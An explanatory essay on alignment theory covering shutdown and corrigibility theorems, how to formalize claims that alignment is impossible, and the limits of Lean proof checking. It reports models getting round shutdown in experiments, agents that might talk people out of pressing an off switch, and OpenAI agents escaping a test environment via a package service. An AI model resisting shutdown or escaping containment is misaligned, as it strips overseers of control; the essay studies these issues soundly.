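*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on social choice theory when raters disagree. A better rule for combining judgments still counts only the people who took part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled judgments of unrepresentative contractors doesn't optimise society's preferences.

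### When one set of values contains the conflict

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, partly because its assumption that people's preferences are incomparable may not hold. He is more worried by theorems in population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist with different levels of welfare. One of these, by Gustaf Arrhenius, leads to a cycle:

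1. Start with a million people who have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 99.
2. Raise them all to 100 and add a huge number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. Benefiting everyone who exists and adding worthwhile lives doesn't make things worse.
3. Put everyone in this larger population at level 2 instead. If there were enough people at level 1, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
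4. Raise everyone to level 3, which is better.

The huge population at level 3 is therefore better than the million at 99. But most people think that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If the million at 99 are such a population, the ranking is inconsistent. One person can hold all four views, so this problem can arise even for an AI aligned with a single person.

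An objective that ranks all possible populations must break one of the four requirements. Eckersley argues that nobody knows which one to give up, so AI systems that make high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single fixed objective. Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

He proposes two kinds of uncertainty instead. The system could leave some comparisons open, but then it must leave at least two of the four open, because any three would settle the fourth. Or it could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four requirements, so the probabilities of violating each requirement add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. For a cycle of k steps, that minimum is 1/k.

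Leaving some outcomes unranked avoids false certainty, but a system that can't compare two outcomes may still have to choose between them. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random or doing nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can also affect who will exist, although none of these problems matter for a chess program.

He also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while systems that are uncertain of their objective won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The exception is large, because a person who can switch off a system threatens almost any objective it might have.

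### Why an agent might protect its off switch

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether people can build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about the difficulty. They use these conditions, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each:

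| Condition | What it requires | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on its other options | All three |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | All three |
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the agent finds one at least as good as the other | Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and uses this to judge its present actions | First |
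| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, if all else is equal | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | First |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y | First |
| Pareto Indifference | Two histories are equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time | Third |
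| Patience | The agent gives up some utility now for enough later, and refuses some gains now that cost too much later | Third |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. These actions change only the chance that someone presses the button. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions will always try to prevent the press if it prefers to stay on, and always try to cause it if it prefers to shut down.

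To see why, suppose the chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes to prevent the pressing and 90% if it interferes to cause it. By Backward Induction, the agent treats its three actions as these three gambles. It doesn't care about the interference itself, so staying on is equally good after any of the three actions, and so is shutting down. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers to stay on prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% or 10% chance. Combining these steps requires Transitivity.

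An agent that is indifferent to everything would leave the button alone, but it would be useless. The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent is likely to care whether the button is pressed. Completeness means that an agent with no preference between X and Y is exactly indifferent between them, so anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other.

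For example, suppose an agent prefers to discover more facts, and can discover between zero and five in either a short life or a long one. This gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. The agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most six pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. In those pairs, it has a reason to interfere with the button whenever it can influence which life it gets.

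Interfering with shutdown usually takes time or energy, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem shows that if the agent meets the conditions in a particular trade-off, it will accept less utility earlier either to avoid a later shutdown or to cause one. The more patient the agent is, the more utility it will give up. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately after today's work or after an idle day. It will give up today's 50 facts to stay on and discover 101 tomorrow.

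### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley goes through the conditions looking for one that a useful agent could safely break. He has since developed the idea of breaking completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer five facts to four whether the history was short or long, but have no preference between a short history and a long one. If it were indifferent between those two, adding a fact to one would make it prefer that one. Under Thornley's proposal, it would still have no preference.

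Having no preference between a shorter life and a longer one removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept it. An agent with no preference between learning five facts in a short life and four in a long one might still give up one fact to live longer. It might then swap the long life for a short one with four facts, which is worse than the short life it started with. A rule against taking an option worse than one it has already turned down would prevent this, but developers would have to train the agent to follow that rule too.

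Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to choose at random between short and long lives while collecting as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the agents came close to both aims, but objects that the method makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the 100, while one that picks each length half the time averages 50.5. This loss grows without limit as long lives offer more coins. Thorstad's objection is fair if the agent has permission to extend its life. If it doesn't, the designers wanted the lower score, and an agent that chooses the long life half the time still does so too often.

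Thorstad also doubts that the First Theorem shows a risk of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. The request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also see ignoring the request as bad in itself, and so would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

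Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button. He worries that an agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, such as blocking access to the button, and still talk people out of pressing it. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show these failures are likely. But Thornley wants assurance that they won't happen, and the dog example doesn't provide that.

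### A guarantee of corrigibility

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a broader goal called corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. According to Thornley, the theorems by Soares and colleagues show roughly that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

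One proposal that Soares and colleagues examined adds a bonus that cancels this incentive. If an agent expects a utility of 10 from staying on and 4 from shutting down, it gets 6 extra for shutting down. Thornley notes that this bonus violates Option Set Independence, and that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail. For example, an agent that expects the same utility either way has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

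Nayebi, who proved the bound on how much communication is needed to reach agreement, has since claimed the first rigorous guarantee of corrigibility. His agent has five separate utilities, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. It never gives up any of a higher one to gain more of a lower one. Nayebi proves that in a formal game where a person can switch the agent off, the agent's best policy is corrigible, even over many steps and when the person and the agent each have only partial information.

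Nayebi's proof assumes that the agent pursues these five utilities, under his formal definitions of terms such as truthfulness. If learning or planning is slightly inaccurate, the bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors. Nayebi also shows that verifying whether a possibly hacked agent is corrigible is undecidable, so nobody can use the proof to check an arbitrary agent.

He also proves that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee every part of corrigibility. Some single scores remain possible. If deference is either 0 or 1 and task performance lies between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises ten times the first plus the second will never choose an action that is certain to be disobedient. It might still accept a 1% risk of disobedience, because that lowers its expected score by only 0.1. Giving deference strict priority prevents this, but an agent that can always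 make the off switch slightly safer may then never get round to its task.

Nayebi's agent avoids Thornley's First Theorem because it cares about the off switch for its own sake, which violates the same condition that Thorstad's obedient AI violates. Nayebi's guarantee shows that corrigible preferences are possible in the game, but someone still has to train a system to have them, and Thornley worries about that step.

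### Do trained systems satisfy the axioms?

People who write voting rules can decide which of Arrow's conditions to violate. A developer who dislikes the Borda count, for example, can switch to another rule. But developers can't simply choose the preferences in Thornley's theorems, because those come from training. His theorems also apply to an AI with a single owner, because they don't depend on people disagreeing.

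The evidence that real systems resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate test of three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining to the models how to shut down.

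These experiments don't test the axioms. A model that changes its behaviour when its instructions change may have a stable preference for following instructions, or no stable preferences at all. To test completeness, researchers would have to find two options between which the model has no preference, then check whether slightly improving one makes the model prefer it. To test transitivity, they would have to look for cycles in the model's choices.

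Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár tried to derive resistance to shutdown from an assumption about training instead. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For each reward function that favours shutdown in certain new situations, swapping two rewards produces another that favours staying on. If the agent has enough ways to stay on, it is unlikely to choose shutdown. Thorstad replies that models generalise from real training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training.

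Thornley presents his theorems as a guide to design, because an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats the axioms as design choices. As its title indicates, it recommends giving up completeness, as Thornley does, and allowing some goals to outweigh any amount of others, as in Nayebi's strict priorities. Reading the theorems as design advice is better than reading them as "no AI will accept shutdown", which they don't prove. But the advice is useful only if developers can train an agent to violate one of the conditions without making it useless. If they can't, the theorems describe a limit on what developers can build, even though every axiom is optional in principle.

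## What must a formal statement fix, and can a proof checker confirm it?

Thornley's theorems list their conditions, so a developer can look for one to give up. The claim "superintelligence cannot be aligned" has no stated conditions, so nobody can prove it, refute it or find a way around it. A provable version must fix the model class, the alignment property, the period and environment, the access and resources of whoever builds or checks the system, the tolerated error, and the order of the quantifiers.

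### From a slogan to a statement

Suppose we define a model class as all programs that fit on a computer of a stated size and pass a chosen set of tests with a given pass mark.

> No program that passes the tests is aligned.

If no program can pass the tests, perhaps because they include solving the halting problem, this sentence is true but uninformative, and so is "Every program that passes the tests is aligned". If some program can pass, the original sentence is neither true nor false until someone defines "aligned".

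If "aligned" means obeying every order, alignment is impossible because no system can obey Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!", but nobody needs a system that obeys every order. A better definition is that an aligned program does not cause serious harm. A serious harm is an event that appears on a written list, such as an accident that kills a thousand people, and would not have happened without the program.

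> Every program that passes the tests causes a serious harm.

A single harmless program would disprove the claim that no program is safe, and a program on a switched-off computer harms nobody. A formal statement must therefore fix a period and an environment.

> Every program that passes the tests and then runs for a year with access to the internet causes a serious harm.

This is false too. A program could contain a list of the test answers and do nothing for the rest of the year. We can exclude such a program by measuring what it does during the year.

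> Every program that does the work of ten thousand engineers for a year, with access to the internet, causes a serious harm.

This is open, but probably false. Most companies with ten thousand engineers go a year without killing a thousand people, and a proof would have to show that no program could do what those engineers do. The comparison is weaker with ten billion engineers, but the proof would still have to cover every possible design.

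### What the builder and the checker can do

Developers care more about the programs people can build and check than about every possible program. How much access a checker has makes a large difference.

> No checker that can send a program a billion messages, but cannot read its code, can always tell whether some message would make the program cause serious harm.

The password argument already proves this if one of the programs is harmless whatever message it receives and has room for an extra rule that makes it do harm when it receives a secret password. The proof doesn't cover a checker who can read the code, because that checker might find the rule at once.

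Builders have limited resources too.

> No procedure that costs less than $100 billion produces a program that does this work for a year without causing a serious harm.

The budget hardly matters to this claim. If a suitable program exists, so does a procedure that simply prints it and needs little computation, even if nobody knows which procedure that is. Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn files of any length into short codes. There are more files than codes, so some files must share a code. Some short program therefore prints two files with the same code, and users are protected because nobody knows that program.

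One way to represent what people know is to limit the procedure's length and let it consult a fixed archive, such as everything published before a stated date. A limit of ten megabytes leaves enough room to describe how to train a system, but usually not enough to contain the finished system. With this limit, the sentence could be true even if a suitable program exists, but whether it is true remains an open question.

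### How much error, and in what order?

> No such procedure produces a program that does this work and is certain not to cause a serious harm.

The stray-radiation argument already proves this, but it fails the overreach test. If we require a risk of at most one in 10,000 during the year instead of certainty, the sentence becomes an open question again. Allowing some error also makes positive theorems possible, such as Nayebi's guarantee in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025).

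The statement must also set a tolerance for the procedure's chance of success. A procedure that types random symbols has some chance of printing any given program, so if a suitable program exists, the claim that every procedure has zero chance of producing it is false. That chance is too small to matter in practice. A useful theorem would show that the chance of success is below something like 1%.

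The order of the quantifiers matters if there are many jobs to do. Let m be a procedure and x a job:

- ∀m ∃x: m fails at x
- ∃x ∀m: m fails at x

Under the upper formula, every procedure fails at some job, but possibly one that nobody needs. Someone could probably prove this with a job designed to contradict the procedure, much as Panigrahy and Sharan's program contradicts the system that judges it. Under the lower formula, every procedure fails at the same job. This is informative only if people want that job done, so the statement should name it in advance.

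It should also fix the standard of evidence in advance. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, require anyone who claims formal assurance to choose the axioms before choosing the statement. Otherwise a developer could add the axiom "this system is safe" and prove it in one line. (In their title, a Π₁ statement is about every case, and a Σ₁ statement is that some case exists.)

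### A candidate worth proving

These choices lead to the following candidate:

> Suppose a procedure is at most 10 megabytes and costs at most $100 billion. Even with access to everything published before a stated date, it has at most a 1% chance of producing both a program that does the work of ten thousand engineers for a year and evidence, valid by a published standard, that the program's chance of causing a serious harm in that year is below one in 10,000.

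In symbols, let M be the set of procedures within these limits and D the archive. A procedure m turns D into a program s and evidence e. K(s) is the number of engineers whose work s does, and V is a published checker for the evidence. The candidate is

∀m ∈ M: Pr[K(s) ≥ 10,000 ∧ V(s, e) = yes] ≤ 0.01, where (s, e) = m(D).

V accepts e only if e is a valid argument, from listed assumptions and recorded measurements, that the risk is low enough. If V rejected everything, the candidate would be true but uninformative, so V should also be able to approve things that people rightly trust, such as aircraft control software.

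The candidate statement has been neither proved nor disproved. Undecidability doesn't settle it, because the procedure can choose which program to build. If someone proved it, a government that required such evidence would know that it had effectively banned these systems, even if they were safe, until people had enough money or knowledge to produce the evidence.

A developer could refute the candidate by describing a procedure within the limits that reliably produces both such a program and evidence V accepts. Neither a safe program without that evidence nor good evidence about a much weaker program would refute it. Failed attempts to find such a procedure would not prove it. Kang and Kim consider an AI that guesses answers and a checker that tests them. If no algorithm can decide which problems have an answer, then any computable rule for when to stop guessing will stop too early on infinitely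 many problems that have one, however good the guesses are.

A proof would be very hard to find. If P = NP in a practical sense, a computer could quickly find a suitable program and its evidence whenever short ones exist and can be checked quickly. A proof would therefore have to show either that no such evidence exists or that finding it is hard, and researchers have proved very little about how hard problems like this are. A conditional theorem seems more realistic, such as one showing that anyone who could produce the program and the evidence could also break a widely used cipher.

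### What Lean checks

If someone published a proof of the candidate, a proof assistant could check every step. The best-known proof assistant is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean treats each theorem as a type and each proof as an object of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel rejects an object that isn't a proof of the stated theorem, much as an ordinary compiler may reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof.

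The kernel has no opinion about definitions. If `System` is any type, Lean accepts this:

```
def Aligned (s : System) : Prop := True
theorem all_aligned (s : System) : Aligned s := trivial
```

The top line defines "Aligned" as a condition that everything meets, and the bottom line proves that every system is aligned. If we replace `True` with `False`, an equally short proof shows that no system is aligned. Both proofs are correct. In a real paper, the definition may run to several pages, which would make the fault much harder to see.

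With good definitions, a checked proof can cover infinitely many runs of a program, which testing can't. Kang and Kim explain that such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Suppose a program controls two traffic lights at a crossing. Both start red, and the program turns one green only while the other is red. The invariant is that at least one light is red, so the two are never green together, however long the program runs.

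Even then, the proof guarantees that the real lights are safe only if the proof checker works correctly, its axioms are consistent, the definitions capture what people mean by safety, and the model matches the actual machine. Any of these conditions can fail. According to Kang and Kim, Lean's developers fixed one bug in 2026 that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later three more that AI testing had found. An OpenAI agent turned one of those three into two ways of proving `False`, from which any statement follows. A second, independent checker makes such bugs less dangerous.

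Ensuring that the formal model matches the real machine is harder. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they escaped from a closed test environment through a service for downloading software packages. The company's tests treated the service as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also use it to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

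### Machine-checked theorems about AI safety

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. The paper presents the proof as a foundation for AI alignment with "machine-checked guarantees". But its code includes "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes" as part of a definition. Lean can check what follows for an AI that fits the definition, but someone still has to show that a real AI fits it.

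*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how high penalties can be while human oversight of AI remains effective. Lean checked seventeen of its theorems, but not the model's more complicated inequalities. The checked theorems are about ordered sets in general, so they would apply equally to any model with the same structure, whether or not it was about AI. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has a Lean proof of its whole theory about the limits of defences against malicious prompts. The proof removes most doubts about the reasoning, but it does not show that the paper's definition of a defence covers the ones developers use.

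### Does the formal statement match the words?

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why no program can check this match automatically. A formula fits a person's request if it allows exactly the results that the person intended, and only that person knows what those are. For example, a manager might ask for a rota in which "nobody works two nights in a row" and get a formula that treats each week separately, so it allows someone to work on Sunday night and again on Monday night. A computer can compare this formula with another formula, but not with what the manager had in mind.

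AI systems now do much of the translation from ordinary language into Lean. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, describe how a translation can drop a condition or swap two quantifiers and still be provable. On their collection of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, checking whether the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the bad translations, and asking a language model to judge them caught 63.3%. Their method, which compares what follows from the formal statement with what should follow from the original, caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3% of the good translations.

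This is useful for mathematics, where experts usually agree about what ought to follow, but they may disagree about what ought to follow from a definition of harm. Translations also depend on unstated context, so Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had to record the assumptions behind each match between an informal phrase and its formal version in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*.

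A translated proof can differ from the original as well. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the expression is 1. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted that proof, but the original was still wrong.

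They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One bound stated in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

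Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is in general harder than the halting problem. Like the other undecidability results, this one concerns the worst case, so an author who notices an ambiguous sentence can still rewrite it.

### Proofs are getting cheaper

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions for ten results it had announced earlier would cost about $2,000 in total.

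These are OpenAI's own figures. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports the mathematician Andrew Sutherland's advice that claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt should be treated as unverified until others can use the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It adds that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions.

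Even so, proofs that once took experts months may soon take very little work. Most of those problems came with definitions that mathematicians had already agreed on. Lean's shared library, for example, defines the Riemann zeta function, and experts can check that definition against the textbooks. Serious harm has no textbook definition. An AI can propose one, but people still have to decide whether it matches what they mean by serious harm.

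In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, while the author chose the questions and checked the main definitions and statements. The same arrangement could produce alignment theorems very quickly, including ones about properties nobody wants.

Many recent alignment theorems have had little outside checking. Young, Gumbau Mezquita, Agarwal, Santos-Grueiro, Yao, Pérez-Acle, and Kang and Kim all released theirs as preprints, which need no referee's approval. Yao acknowledges using language models to help develop the proofs.

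Lean would have caught some of the mistakes. It would have rejected Yao's step from a safety margin to measure zero and Agarwal's unproved step from different alignment scores to different verdicts. But it would have accepted Young's theorem about harm, despite the circular definition of "external". It would also have accepted Panigrahy and Sharan's proof whether they called their system "safe" or "accurate", because the proof is the same under either name.

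Referees can question definitions as well as proofs, but they don't always do so. A journal published Melo and colleagues' paper under a title that overstates its result.

### The theorems in public debate

People who use these theorems to argue about policy often change the claim partway through. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum cites Rice's theorem, Gödel's theorem and a result in cybernetics to argue that no general-purpose AI system can be provably safe. It starts from the point that no universal algorithm can verify safety, which is close to what Rice's theorem shows. But Rice's theorem doesn't imply the post's conclusion, which is the certification claim. The post also cites Melo and colleagues, who propose building systems from parts already proved aligned.

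The cybernetics result is the Conant–Ashby theorem of 1970, which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The post takes it to mean that a safety check must be as complex as the system it checks. The proof shows only that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds the same way to the same state of the system. It can give the same response to many different states. A thermostat, for example, needs only two responses to the countless possible states of the air in a room.

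The post's recommendations are sensible and include several layers of defence, a budget for the remaining risk, and subsystems that people can formally verify. None of them depends on the theorems. A developer could need all of them even if safety proofs were possible, because a proof might be about the wrong model.

Haider makes a similar argument from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true. Haider imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1, that takes an action only if it can prove that the consequences are good, and that tries to build a more powerful successor, Deep Thought 2. Haider concludes that verification of such systems can only be probabilistic.

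Löb's theorem does block one natural argument. If Deep Thought 2 will also act only on proofs, and both machines use the same axioms, Deep Thought 1 can't prove in general that whatever its successor proves safe is safe. It can still prove particular facts about its successor, for example that a certain part of the code never lets it open a valve. People can also reason about both machines with stronger axioms. They then have to trust those axioms, but Kang and Kim note that assuming once that the axioms are consistent is enough for every safety proof of this kind that uses them.

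Citing Alfonseca and colleagues, Haider advises accepting containment with a small error rate. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't rule out a checker whose only mistakes are rejecting safe programs either. Someone who reads the theorem as proof that a few disasters are unavoidable might not look for such a checker. The theorem doesn't show that either option would work for a superintelligence, and it gives no error rate for a regulator to write into a rule.
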